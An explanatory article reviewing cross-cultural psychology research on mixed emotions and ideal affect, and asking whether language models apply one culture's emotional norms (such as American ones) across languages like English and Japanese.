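# Do language models apply one culture's emotional norms in every language?

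## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Emotional norms are a group's shared expectations about what people should feel in a situation, which feelings are good to have, and which to show. They differ between cultures. People now write to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in dozens of languages, sometimes about their feelings. A model may be fluent in Japanese and still answer with American emotional norms, or with norms that no human group holds. Researchers have begun to test which of these happens.

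Suppose an office worker tells two AI assistants, in English, that her manager promoted her this morning and gave the colleague at the next desk a formal warning this afternoon. The first assistant congratulates her, tells her that she earned it and that her colleague's trouble is not her fault, and asks how she plans to celebrate. The second also congratulates her, but says it must be awkward to be happy next to someone who is having such a bad day, and suggests that she thank the people who helped her and wait until next week to announce the promotion. Both replies are kind and in good English. The first makes sense if the happiness belongs to her alone and the unease only spoils it, while the second makes sense if the unease is fitting because her luck and her colleague's are connected.

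*Cultural Differences in Mixed Emotions* reviews research in which Japanese respondents reported more mixed feelings than Americans in mainly pleasant events. A promotion is one such event. The researcher Tamara Sims, who compared Americans with Chinese, told Stanford News in 2015 that Americans know how to look for a silver lining but are "less likely to see the bad in the good". An American may therefore think a Chinese acquaintance who feels bad at a good event is depressed, when that person feels what their culture expects. An assistant that applies the American norm could make the same mistake with a user.

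### A map of feelings, and what it leaves out

Psychologists commonly describe a feeling by its valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal, or how activated it is, from calm or sleepy to excited or alarmed. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, drew valence as a horizontal axis and arousal as a vertical one, and argued that feelings fall on a circle centered where the axes cross. Pleasure lies at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, pure arousal at 90, distress at 135, misery at 180, depression at 225, sleepiness at 270 and contentment at 315. On a circle of radius one, a feeling at angle θ has valence cos θ and arousal sin θ.

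To test the arrangement, Russell asked 36 Canadian students to sort 28 emotion words under the eight headings, and then to arrange the headings in a circle with opposites facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the predicted order, and most of the others came close. Russell used the sorting to calculate an angle for each word. "Happy" was at 7.8 degrees, nearly all pleasure (valence 0.99, arousal 0.14), and "excited" was at 48.6 degrees, with slightly more arousal than pleasure (valence 0.66, arousal 0.75). *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports that the two dimensions also organise emotion words inside language models, in both English and Chinese.

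The circle model doesn't easily explain the promoted worker's feelings. It places a person's feeling at one point at any moment, and happiness and sadness lie almost opposite each other, so being happy should rule out being sad. Mixed emotions are pleasant and unpleasant feelings that occur together, in one moment or over a period. In *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) looked for them in a setting likely to produce them. They surveyed filmgoers in Columbus, Ohio, before or after *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy about a father and son in a concentration camp. Each person answered separate yes-or-no questions about feeling happy and feeling sad, and rated the strength of a feeling only after a yes, because people tend to read the "not happy" end of an ordinary scale as "sad". Ten per cent of those going in said they felt both, compared with 44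 per cent of those coming out.

Similarly, 20 per cent of students at the University of Chicago said they felt both happy and sad on an ordinary day, and 50 per cent said so on graduation day. Reports of other opposite pairs, such as calm and tense, did not rise, as they would have if the students had been agreeing carelessly. Larsen and colleagues still hold that people mostly feel either happy or sad and that the mixture tends not to last. These studies took place at American cinemas and universities, so mixed emotions are not unique to East Asia, though cultures may differ in how readily and when they arise.

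On a single scale from bad to good, someone who is both happy and sad scores in the middle, as does someone who feels little. Detecting mixed emotions, in people or in a model's output, therefore requires measuring pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately.

The map also shows only how a person feels, not how they would like to feel. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford, calls the first actual affect and the second ideal affect. Two nurses may both be tense at the end of a shift, but one wants to feel calm and the other wants the excitement of a night out. Both want a pleasant state, so their wishes differ in arousal, which is high in excitement and low in calm, rather than in valence. Cultures differ in which of these states they value more. Tsai's affect valuation theory holds that culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect.

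A position on the circle also doesn't show how a feeling affects relationships. Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa, in *Cultural affordances and emotional experience* (2006), distinguished engaging emotions, which tie a person to others, from disengaging ones, which assert the separate self. Both kinds can be pleasant or unpleasant. Engaging emotions include friendliness and guilt, and disengaging ones include pride and anger. In the office, pride in the promotion sets the worker apart from her colleague, while a twinge of guilt keeps them connected. Kitayama and colleagues proposed that Japanese culture encourages engaging emotions and North American culture disengaging ones.

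Daily routine may be part of the reason. Japanese schoolchildren end the day with *hansei*, a critical look at their own shortcomings. *Cultural regulation of emotion* argues that such habits make shame more likely, whereas European American social life is full of practices that make people feel special. These differences do not make the two populations emotional opposites. In *The cultural shaping of emotion*, Tsai (2013) says that researchers now ask which aspects of emotional life differ across cultures and which do not, rather than sorting emotions into universal and culturally made ones. Most of the research covers North America and East Asia, so evidence is limited for much of the world.

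### Everyday theories of emotion

The advice to go and celebrate and the advice to wait a week rest on different theories of emotion. "Theory" here means people's everyday assumptions about what emotions are, which ones go together and which are good, rather than a model like Russell's. Russell wrote that people might have an "implicit theory of emotions", implicit because few could state it in full and researchers have to infer it from people's judgements.

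*Why Beliefs About Emotion Matter* (Ford and Gross, 2019) organises beliefs about emotions around whether emotions are good or bad and whether people can control them. The beliefs can be quite specific, for instance that anger harms relationships when people express it, or that slight anxiety helps in an exam. They can also affect how people feel. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers led some participants to value happiness highly. After a pleasant experience, those participants were less happy than a comparison group, perhaps because they were measuring themselves against a higher standard. If so, an assistant that keeps telling people how good they ought to feel could make them less happy.

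Another belief is about where emotions are. *Emotions as Within or Between People?* (Uchida, Townsend and colleagues, 2009) opens by describing how students respond when asked where emotion comes from. Americans will probably answer "from inside me" and point to their own bodies. Japanese students will often make a circling gesture away from the body before pointing to themselves, and answer, "It comes from outside."

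Uchida and colleagues looked for this difference in television interviews with athletes from the 2004 Olympics. American and Japanese interviewers asked about feelings equally often, in a little under a third of their questions, and athletes from the two countries were about equally likely to name an emotion in reply. When the question concerned other people, however, Japanese athletes were more likely to name one. Asked how their family had supported them, a Japanese athlete spoke of being really happy to meet the family's expectations, while an American said that their mother had always been encouraging but named no feeling. Another Japanese athlete, reminded of the fans waiting at the airport, recalled being really happy but also sad at not having met everyone's expectations, a mixed emotion with its source in other people. The study covered only eleven interviews, and the odds ratio was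 about 7 × 10¹⁴. Ratios that large appear when one group almost never gives the answer in question, so the result is informative only about the direction of the difference.

The experiments that followed are easier to interpret. Students at Kyoto and Stanford described how an athlete typically reacts to winning an Olympic final. The Americans mentioned about twice as many purely self-focused emotions as the Japanese (1.15 per description against 0.54), and the Japanese mentioned more emotions that involved others, such as gratitude to a coach (0.46 against 0.17). Other students saw a photograph of a medal-winning swimmer, either with three teammates or cropped to show only the swimmer, and wrote a description in the swimmer's voice. Japanese students used more emotion words when the teammates were in the picture (2.38 against 1.64), and Americans used more when the swimmer was alone (1.91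 against 1.44). A repeat with another swimmer and new students gave the same pattern, though the effect was weaker among the Japanese students.

The difference appeared when students described an athlete of their own nationality, but not a foreign one. People do not seem to apply their own theory of emotion to everybody, so a fair test of a model has to specify whose feelings are in question.

Uchida and colleagues use these results to explain why some studies portray the Japanese as emotionally restrained even though Japanese media dwell on feelings more than American media do. When laboratory researchers ask about one person in isolation, they remove the circumstances that, in the Japanese theory, give rise to emotions. The evidence comes from students writing about Olympic athletes, and Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that everyday conversation may differ.

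### How a model could acquire a theory of emotion

A language model first learns to predict text. If most people who mention a promotion in that text go on to describe celebrating it, the model will tend to do the same. The mix of languages in the training text therefore matters, and Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) note in *Expressing Social Emotions* that this text comes disproportionately from English-speaking and Western sources.

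A model may still learn Japanese emotional norms when Japanese makes up a smaller share of its training text. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) suggests that a language's structure and use carry cultural patterns of emotion, in which case a model could learn them along with the grammar. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) argues the opposite, based on how developers built multilingual models at the time. Some trained a model to place an English sentence and its translation at the same point in its internal space. Even without that step, training on parallel material, such as Wikipedia articles on the same topic in several languages, brings the languages closer together in that space. This helps with translation, but a Chinese speaker might well not use the standard equivalent of "I feel frustrated"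 where an American would say it, and a model that places both sentences at the same point loses that difference.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, often using human preference ratings. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that developers optimise for one general standard of helpfulness and safety rather than for local norms, and that this can hide cultural differences the model had learned from text. This mechanism is plausible, but Hu and colleagues inferred it from finished models and did not compare a model before and after post-training.

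### Three hypotheses

These mechanisms lead to different expectations about what a model will say when asked, in English and then in Japanese, how the promoted worker would feel.

| Hypothesis | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One Anglophone norm everywhere | Answers like those of Americans, with pleasure and pride to the fore | The same answers, in Japanese words |
| Norms that switch with the language | Answers like those of Americans | Answers like those of Japanese people, with more unease and more thought for the colleague |
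| An assistant manner that belongs to no culture | Answers unlike those of Americans, for instance warm and positive whatever the event | Answers unlike those of Japanese people; any change from English does not follow the human difference |

Havaldar and colleagues defended the Anglophone hypothesis for the models of 2023. The switching hypothesis treats the model like a bilingual person who moves between two sets of habits. Hu and colleagues reject switching and favour a view they call "Machine Culture", which is close to the third hypothesis. They also consider whether a model reflects its developers' culture. For an American model, that would be much the same as the Anglophone norm, but for a Chinese model it would not.

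Comparing a model's English and Japanese answers is not enough to show whether it applies one culture's emotional norms in both languages. Identical answers could reflect the Anglophone norm or a manner that belongs to no culture, and only data from people can distinguish the two. Different answers are evidence that the model switches norms only if they differ in the same direction as Americans and Japanese do. A model could also switch on one measure but not on another.

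People who share a language or a country can belong to different cultures. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used Spanish to prompt models for both Mexican and Chilean participants, and *Feeling Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* treats Han and Mongolian Chinese as separate subcultures within China. Researchers can therefore vary the prompt language separately from the cultural persona, an instruction to answer as a member of a named group, and the two can have different effects. Havaldar and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When the prompt was in English and included "You live in Japan", GPT-4 described feeling nervous and anxious. When the prompt was in Japanese and named no country, it said the confrontation would be fun and exciting, which an annotator marked as culturally inappropriate. The Japanese verb in that prompt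 can also describe a contest between rivals, so the translation may explain some of the cheerfulness.

A model's rating of its own or anyone else's feelings is output, not proof that the model feels anything. Hu and colleagues likewise regard culture in a model as a regularity of behaviour, not a set of beliefs. A high rating for guilt is still useful evidence about what the model is likely to write to the woman with the promotion.

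## How mixed feelings differ between cultures

Several studies since the late 1990s have found that East Asians report good and bad feelings together more readily than North Americans do. Psychologists first attributed this to differences in how people reason about contradiction. Others think it has more to do with how much people's feelings depend on what happens to others. Researchers also disagree about the size of the difference, largely because their ways of measuring mixed emotions can give opposite results.

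### Dialectical thinking

In 1999 Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett described dialectical thinking, a habit of thought more common in East Asia. People who think this way expect contradiction and change, and tolerate opposites side by side. *Cultural Differences in Mixed Emotions* (2021), by Peng and four co-authors, sums it up in three principles. Two opposing positions can both be true (contradiction), they may hold at different times (change), and all things are interrelated (holism). The paper traces these ideas to Confucianism, Taoism and Buddhism, and contrasts them with Aristotle's logic, in which a statement is either true or false, never both.

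The same reasoning can apply to feelings. People who accept that opposites can both be true can easily be happy and sad about a promotion, while people who expect one of the two to be false may try to work out which emotion they really feel.

Bagozzi, Wong and Yi tested this idea in 1999 with Americans, Chinese and Koreans, in a study that Yik (2007) recounts in *Culture, gender, and the bipolarity of momentary affect*. American women who reported more positive feeling reported much less negative feeling, and the same pattern was weaker in American men. In the Chinese sample, the correlation was strongly positive for women and weakly positive for men, and the Korean results were similar. The proposed explanation for the sex difference was that women absorb their culture's ideas about emotion more thoroughly. But later researchers, including Yik, found only small differences between men and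 women.

Schimmack, Oishi and Diener (2002) extended the comparison to 38 nations. According to *Wanting to Maximize the Positive and Minimize the Negative* (Sims, Tsai and colleagues, 2015), they found that people's reports of how often they felt good and how often they felt bad were less negatively correlated in nations where Buddhism, Hinduism and Confucianism were more prevalent. A nation's degree of individualism or collectivism did not predict the correlation.

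In 2010, Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues tested whether dialectical thinking causes mixed feelings, which a comparison of nations can't show. They had Americans and Chinese think and write about personal experiences full of contradictory circumstances. These participants then judged their experiences to be more mixed than a control group did. This is the most direct evidence for the dialectical account, although writing about contradictions could also change how people describe their feelings without changing the feelings.

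### Three ways to measure a mixture

Researchers have used "mixed emotions" for at least three different measurements. The first is co-occurrence, or how much a person feels both good and bad in a single situation. The second is the correlation between good and bad feelings across moments within one person, which shows whether their bad feelings tend to fall when their good ones rise. The third is the same correlation across people, which shows whether people who have more good feelings also tend to have more bad ones.

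Suppose three people each rate their happiness and sadness three times in one day, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). This table gives invented ratings, with happiness first and sadness second.

| Person | Morning | Midday | Evening | Average for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Ben | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Cleo | 6, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 6 | 3, 3 |

Each person's sadness rises exactly as their happiness falls, so the correlation within each person is −1. Across people, the correlation between the daily averages is +1, because Cleo feels both emotions more strongly than Ben, and Ben more strongly than Ana. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that happiness and sadness rise and fall together.

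Neither number shows whether anybody felt both at once. To measure this, researchers can take the smaller of the two ratings at a given moment, an index called MIN. It is 0 for everyone in the morning and the evening, when one of the feelings is absent. At midday it is 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 3 for Cleo, so all three had mixed feelings despite their perfectly negative correlations. Conversely, someone who rates happiness at 6, 5 and 6 and sadness at 1, 0 and 1 has a correlation of +1 but hardly any mixed feelings. For this reason, the 2021 paper treats correlations as a poor guide to how often feelings co-occur, and much of the early cross-cultural evidence consisted of correlations.

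In experience sampling, researchers signal people at intervals through the day and ask how they feel, which shows how each person's positive and negative feelings vary together. Sims and colleagues cite one such study of Canadian undergraduates, in which the average within-person correlation between positive and negative feeling was −.25 for European Canadians and −.12 for East Asian Canadians, most of them of Chinese background. Both correlations are weak. Squaring them suggests that the two kinds of feeling shared roughly 6 per cent of their variation in the first group and 1.4 per cent in the second, so even among European Canadians, how good someone felt was a poor guide to how bad they felt.

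Real data can show the same split as the invented table. Scollon, Diener and colleagues (2005), in *An Experience Sampling and Cross-Cultural Investigation*, sampled the moods of 386 students up to seven times a day for a week. Within individuals, pleasant and unpleasant mood were strongly negatively correlated in every group. These correlations were stronger than the Canadian ones, probably in part because Scollon and colleagues correlated underlying factors rather than raw ratings, which removes some measurement error. Across individuals, the two moods were positively correlated among Japanese and Asian Americans, and uncorrelated among European Americans, Hispanics and Indians. The Indian result fits poorly with the dialectical account, since Schimmack and colleagues had counted Hinduism among the dialectical traditions.

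### Single moments and whole months

Yik thinks that much of the apparent cultural difference comes from asking about long periods. Schimmack and colleagues, for example, asked how often people had felt various emotions in the past month. A person who was happy on Monday and sad on Thursday will report both, without having had mixed feelings on either day. Even when a questionnaire asks whether someone feels love or guilt "right now", they may answer for this period of their life.

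The choice of emotion words also affects the results. Kitayama and colleagues found a positive correlation in Japan between feelings they classed as positive (proud, superior, on top of the world) and feelings they classed as negative (ashamed, guilty, indebted). Yik replies that feeling superior may be as undesirable as feeling ashamed in East Asia, in which case the correlation is between two sets of undesirable feelings.

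To avoid these problems, Yik reanalysed answers from 3,084 students in eight samples, covering English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In seven of the samples, the students had recalled one clear moment from the day before, such as just after breakfast. They rated that moment on words such as "happy", "content", "unhappy" and "miserable", using three answer formats. Yik combined the formats to remove much of the measurement error from the estimated correlation between pleasure and displeasure, which lay between −.80 and −.91 in all five languages.

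True opposites need not produce a correlation of −1 on scales like these. A slightly sad person and a miserable person both mark "not at all" for happiness, so the happiness rating stops falling while the sadness rating continues to rise. Yik therefore accepts anything from −.47 to −1 as consistent with opposites. That range is wide enough to include Ana, Ben and Cleo's correlations over the day, even though all three feel mixed at midday. Most moments after breakfast are also uneventful, and Larsen and colleagues found far more mixed feelings on graduation day than on an ordinary one. A cultural difference that appears only at such events would barely show up in Yik's samples.

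When Yik analysed each sample separately, the Japanese correlation was weaker, at −.77, than those of the other seven samples, which ranged from −.87 to −.93. Both Chinese samples had correlations of −.88, close to the Spanish sample's −.89, which is hard to reconcile with a single East Asian pattern. Schimmack reanalysed the published figures and concluded that dialectical thinking does weaken the opposition, even for single moments. Yik replied in *The bipolarity of momentary affect* (2009) that the opposition holds in all five languages, and left the small differences for future research to explain. Yik and Schimmack used the same correlations and disagree mostly about how much a difference of that size matters.

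Researchers haven't settled whether opposite feelings can ever occur at exactly the same moment. Moore and Martin (2022), in *Taking Stock and Moving Forward*, note that self-reports alone won't settle the question, because people who report both feelings may be describing their judgement of a situation. They still consider the reports worth studying, much as psychologists study false memories. The reports may be enough for a comparison with language models, since a model's output can only be compared with what people say they feel.

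### The difference appears in pleasant events

Miyamoto, Uchida and Ellsworth (2010), in *Culture and mixed emotions*, looked at particular situations rather than correlations, which pool all kinds of occasions. They asked Japanese and American respondents to describe occasions when they had felt mixed emotions, and the two groups listed mostly similar ones. They then presented these situations to new respondents. The Japanese reported more mixed emotions than the Americans in the mainly pleasant situations, but the two groups did not differ in situations that were mainly unpleasant or about equally good and bad.

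The situations in the first study came from other people, so respondents might have been guessing how one should feel in them. In a second study, participants recalled pleasant, unpleasant and mixed situations from their own lives, and the same pattern appeared.

Miyamoto and colleagues found that in pleasant situations, self-agency, or how far people saw themselves as responsible for what had happened, statistically accounted for at least part of the difference between the two countries. An American who thinks "I earned this" has little reason to feel uneasy, while someone who gives more of the credit to colleagues or luck may also think of people who had less help or luck. However, the analysis can't establish that the judgement comes first, since feeling uneasy about a success might lead people to claim less of the credit.

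In *Situational differences in dialectical emotions* (2010), Leu, Mesquita and colleagues gave 47 European American, 40 Chinese and 121 Japanese students standardised stories and asked what the main character would feel. The cultural groups differed in how they combined pleasant and unpleasant emotions only when the story was positive, the same pattern Miyamoto and colleagues found with a different method. East Asian students also named more feelings that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant, especially in the mixed stories. Leu and colleagues suggest that these students may have delayed judging the situation because they expected it to change. The sample of 40 Chinese students is too small to show much about China on its own.

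This boundary also helps answer a standard objection to this research, that the cultural difference reflects how people use rating scales rather than what they feel. *Cultural Differences in Response Styles* reports that people of East Asian heritage tend to give more moderate and more ambivalent answers to questionnaires than people of European heritage. Someone who avoids the ends of a scale might rate Cleo's morning 5 and 1 rather than 6 and 0, which would raise MIN from 0 to 1 with no change in feeling. But a habit of moderate answering should also raise the apparent mixture in unpleasant events, and neither team found that. Sims and colleagues add that response style did not explain the difference between the two groups of Canadians. The objection is not fully answered, because dialectical thinking may itself be one source of moderate answers. Correcting for response style could then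 remove part of the difference researchers are trying to measure.

The 2021 paper by Peng and his co-authors is a more serious challenge. They showed two advertisements to 160 American and 158 Chinese participants and asked how they would feel in the situations described. The mainly pleasant advertisement was about a late grandfather who had lived long enough to help raise the narrator, and the mainly unpleasant one was about leaving a neighbourhood and its friends. On a scale from 1 to 7, average MIN for the pleasant advertisement was 1.58 among Americans and 1.71 among Chinese participants. For the unpleasant one, the averages were 2.05 and 2.02. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a second index, which also accounts for how evenly the two feelings balance, showed no significant differences either. Yet the Chinese participants did score higher on a questionnaire about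 dialectical thinking.

The grandfather advertisement was a weak test, since it produced little sadness in either group and only 53 per cent of participants said they felt any conflict. The small difference between the groups was also in the direction Miyamoto and colleagues would predict. Still, the study did not find the effect in a larger sample than Leu and colleagues used, with Chinese rather than Japanese participants and with working adults as well as students. Together with Yik's figures, this suggests that the evidence for a difference is stronger for Japan than for China.

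The two groups in the advertisement study did differ in how tense and nervous they expected to feel. Americans expected much more discomfort than Chinese participants in the unpleasant situation (4.22 against 2.97), which would be consistent with Americans tolerating contradiction less. Chinese participants expected slightly more discomfort in the pleasant situation (1.88 against 1.52). So two people may report equal amounts of happiness and sadness but differ in how much the combination bothers them.

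### Belief about opposites, or concern for other people

A dialectical thinker might be uneasy about a promotion because they expect good luck to turn. Someone who sees themselves as closely tied to others, which psychologists call interdependence, might be uneasy because a colleague is in trouble. Both would rate their feelings as mixed, but only the second would advise a promoted friend to wait a week before announcing the news.

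The evidence is split between dialectical philosophy and collectivism as explanations. The 38-nation study supported the first. Sims and colleagues describe a study by Hui, Fok and Bond in which people with a more dialectical view of themselves reported more mixed feelings at pleasant events, while an interdependent view of the self made no difference. But Sims and colleagues also report that interdependence partly explained the results of Miyamoto and colleagues, whose Japanese participants felt more responsible for others when they succeeded and therefore had more mixed feelings.

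Grossmann, Huynh and Ellsworth compared interdependence and dialectical belief as explanations in *Emotional complexity* (2016). Two of their three studies used reports of emotional experience from six countries, which Government Executive (2016) lists as Russia, the United States, Japan, India, Germany and the United Kingdom. They measured both the correlation within a person and the prevalence of mixed emotions, so their conclusion rests on more than one index. They also measured how finely people distinguished one emotion from another, which some researchers also call emotional complexity. Interdependence accounted for more of the variation than dialectical belief did, both between countries and between individuals.

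The finding that cultures differ only in pleasant events also seems to favour interdependence over dialectical thinking as the explanation. If dialectical thinkers believe that opposites always go together, they should find some good in a bad event as readily as some bad in a good one, so East Asians should report more mixed feelings in both. Interdependence could explain the difference, because success gives people a more obvious reason than failure does to think about who did less well. This argument isn't conclusive, because Americans may look for the good in bad events for reasons of their own, which would remove the difference in unpleasant events. In a University of Waterloo announcement, Grossmann illustrated the cultural difference with an unpleasant event, a job loss that people in other-oriented cultures might also see as a chance to spend time with family. Miyamoto, Leu and their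 colleagues found no cultural difference in events of this kind.

Sims and colleagues propose that how people want to feel also influences their mixed feelings, and tested this on students and on adults aged 20 to 79. Most of the other evidence comes from students, whose successes and failures are largely academic.

### Differences within English, and between one person's languages

For the remaining study in *Emotional complexity*, Grossmann and colleagues counted how often a positive emotion word appeared within two words of a negative one on 1.3 million English-language web pages from ten countries. According to The Atlantic's *The Countries Where People Are the Most Emotionally Complex*, pages from Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore had significantly higher rates of these pairings than pages from Britain, Ireland, North America, Australia and New Zealand. South African pages fell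 between the two groups.

The count is crude because it scores "happy, not sad" as a mixture, just like "happy but sad". It also includes web text of every kind, much of which is not about the writer's own feelings. But rating scales and translation cannot explain the result, because nobody filled in a scale and every page was in English. English text evidently does not follow a single emotional norm, so what a language model learns from it will depend on which countries' pages make up most of it.

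A person's pattern can also change without a move to another country. *Within-Person Changes in the Structure of Emotion*, a diary study in *Psychological Science*, followed East Asian Canadians who live in two cultures. Their good and bad feelings were inversely related when they saw themselves as Western or had recently spoken a non-Asian language, but this relationship disappeared when they saw themselves as Asian or were talking to someone in an Asian language.

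This is the closest human parallel to a model whose emotional norms change with the prompt language. The parallel is imperfect because people who have just been speaking an Asian language have probably also been in different company, perhaps at home with their parents, and the diaries can't separate the effects of language and company.

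## Which feelings people want to have, and how that differs between cultures

Some people may have few mixed feelings because they don't want them. Someone who thinks a promotion ought to feel wonderful has a motive to put the colleague's warning out of mind, whatever they believe about opposites. To test this, researchers have to measure the feelings people want separately from the feelings they have, which is the aim of affect valuation theory.

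### Measuring what people want to feel

According to this theory, culture shapes the feelings people want (ideal affect) more than the feelings they have (actual affect), while temperament does the opposite. The proposed reason for culture's influence is that people learn from those around them what is good and proper, including which feelings are. Dave (2026) explains that actual affect also depends heavily on temperament, immediate circumstances and how well a person can regulate their feelings. The theory also holds that people act to get the feelings they want, for example through the products they buy and the doctors they choose.

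Tsai predicts which feelings a culture will value from what those feelings help people do. American culture encourages people to influence others and change their surroundings, and excitement helps people act. East Asian cultures encourage people to adjust to others, which requires holding back and paying attention, and calm helps with that. Tsai therefore expects European Americans to value high-arousal positive states such as excitement more than East Asians do, and low-arousal positive states such as calm less.

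The usual measure is a questionnaire called the Affect Valuation Index. Participants rate how much they feel each state on a list over a typical week, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), and then how much they would ideally like to feel it. The score for high-arousal positive states is typically the average of the ratings for "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated", and the score for low-arousal positive states is the average for "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed".

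Because groups differ in how they use rating scales, researchers often standardise each person's answers by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the spread of their answers. Suppose one person rates their ideal excitement, calm, sadness and hostility at 5, 5, 1 and 1, and a more cautious person rates them at 4, 4, 2 and 2. Their standardised scores are identical. The standardised scores show which feelings each person ranks above others, and by how much relative to the spread of their own answers.

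*Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006) reports two studies that used the index. One compared European Americans with East Asian Americans, and the other compared European Americans, Chinese Americans and Hong Kong Chinese. European Americans valued excitement more and calm less than Hong Kong Chinese did. Chinese Americans valued excitement as much as European Americans did, and calm more than either of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly in how excited or calm they actually felt, so a survey of actual feelings would not have shown the difference.

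European Americans valued excitement above calm in one study but valued the two about equally in the other, so these results do not mean that Americans want excitement instead of calm.

Ideals also affect what counts as being unwell. Stanford Magazine's *Joy to the World* reports Tsai's warning that many tools for assessing depression and anxiety assume an extroverted, typically American idea of well-being. A calm person who wants to be calm might score badly on a tool that treats enthusiasm as a sign of health. The article also reports that American patients are often reluctant to take lithium, which flattens the highs of bipolar disorder, while patients in Hong Kong take it more readily.

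### Two decades of data

*Ideal affect in daily life* (Tsai, 2017) reports that later studies largely replicated the 2006 results, including with Koreans and Japanese. A much larger analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has since confirmed the difference in excitement but not the one in calm. It pooled the individual answers of 31,034 people from 124 datasets, which many research teams collected between 2002 and 2023.

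The pooled data support separating ideal from actual affect. The correlation between wanting a feeling and having it was below .50 for every kind of feeling, including excitement (.44) and calm (.28). People also wanted to feel better than they did. On average, they rated "happy", "content" and "satisfied" 4.23 as ideal feelings and 3.20 as actual ones.

The next table compares European Americans with East Asians using Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

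| Feelings | Gap in ideal affect | Gap in actual affect |
|---|---|---|
| Excited, enthusiastic, elated | 0.32, European Americans higher | 0.08, not significant |
| Calm, peaceful, relaxed | 0.15, European Americans higher | 0.08, East Asians higher |
| Hostile, nervous, fearful | 0.22, East Asians higher | 0.04, not significant |
| Dull, sleepy, sluggish | 0.51, East Asians higher | 0.18, East Asians higher |
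| All pleasant minus all unpleasant | 0.48, European Americans higher | 0.13, European Americans higher |

In every row the gap in ideal affect is larger than the gap in actual affect, as the theory predicts. But the groups still overlap a great deal in ideal affect. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.32 means that a randomly chosen European American values excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59 per cent of the time. An assistant that inferred a user's ideal affect from their language alone would often be wrong.

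The largest gaps are in unpleasant feelings, which the 2006 predictions about excitement and calm did not cover. East Asians do not want to be sluggish or afraid, and rate these states well below their own averages, but they reject them less strongly than European Americans do.

The result for calm reverses the original finding. Tsai and colleagues think European Americans have come to value calm more, perhaps because of stressful events since 2001 or the spread of meditation. European Americans' ratings of ideal calm rose with the year of data collection, but only by 0.009 points a year, or less than a fifth of a point over two decades. The evidence for a specifically American trend is weak, since the difference between the groups' trends narrowly missed significance. The reversal also came from other teams' datasets. In the datasets from Tsai's team, which usually recruits participants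 by stricter cultural criteria, European Americans and East Asians valued calm equally.

People's behaviour may also have differed from their stated ideals. In trust-game experiments, East Asians entrusted more money to calm partners than to excited or neutral ones. European Americans gave equally to calm and excited partners, even though they said they valued calm more than excitement.

### East and West are not two camps

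The meta-analysis also compared East Asian populations with one another. The standardised score for ideal excitement was 0.28 among Japanese, 0.53 among Chinese, 0.59 among Taiwanese and 0.64 among South Koreans. The gap between Japanese and South Koreans (d = 0.85) is more than twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole. The South Korean score is close to the European American score of 0.68. Tsai and colleagues had expected South Koreans to value excitement more, partly because Christianity is more common in South Korea and emphasises such states more than Buddhism does. A model that gave the same "East Asian" answers in Japanese and Korean would therefore be wrong in at least one of the two languages.

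The feelings people want to have also vary within a population. Older people in all three cultural groups wanted less excitement than younger people, and people who placed themselves higher on the social scale wanted less calm.

There is little data from most of the world to compare a model with. More than half of Tsai and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, and another quarter lived in East Asia. All 208 African participants were in Ghana. Brazil, Mexico and Colombia contributed 1,105 people between them. Tsai and colleagues list no South Asian country among the places where they collected data. They did not compare averages for countries with so few participants, but they are now gathering data in India, Turkey and Jordan.

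The American pattern may be the unusual one. *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study that found the drive to pursue positive emotions above all else mostly in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. If that is right, an assistant that applies American ideals everywhere would conflict with the preferences of many people outside East Asia as well.

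### Wanting the good without the bad

Sims and colleagues proposed that people who want to maximise pleasant feelings and minimise unpleasant ones end up with fewer mixed feelings. They suggested several ways this could happen. A student might choose easy, enjoyable courses over stressful ones. Someone who gets an A might dwell on their own achievement and not on friends who did badly. People might also savour a good mood or dampen a bad one once it has started.

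The first study had 137 adult participants from the San Francisco Bay Area, about half European American and half Chinese American. Five times a day for a week, a handheld computer prompted them to rate how much they felt various emotions at that moment and how much they would ideally like to feel them. In a second study, 354 students in California, Hong Kong and Beijing did the same six times a day.

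The ideal and actual columns in the next table show the average rating of pleasant feelings minus the average rating of unpleasant ones, with both rated from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much a person's pleasant feeling changed when their unpleasant feeling rose by one point.

| Group | Ideal | Actual | Change in pleasant feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American adults | 2.59 | 1.45 | −0.73 |
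| Chinese American adults | 1.90 | 1.30 | −0.27 |
| European American students | 2.55 | 1.08 | −0.50 |
| Chinese American students | 2.32 | 1.10 | −0.46 |
| Beijing students | 1.46 | 1.04 | −0.14 |
| Hong Kong students | 1.35 | 0.88 | −0.01 |

Cultural group accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the feelings adults wanted to have (ideal affect) and 36 per cent among students, but only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in the feelings people actually had (actual affect). The groups were about equally happy overall, but feeling worse went with a steep drop in pleasant feelings among European American adults and almost no change in Hong Kong.

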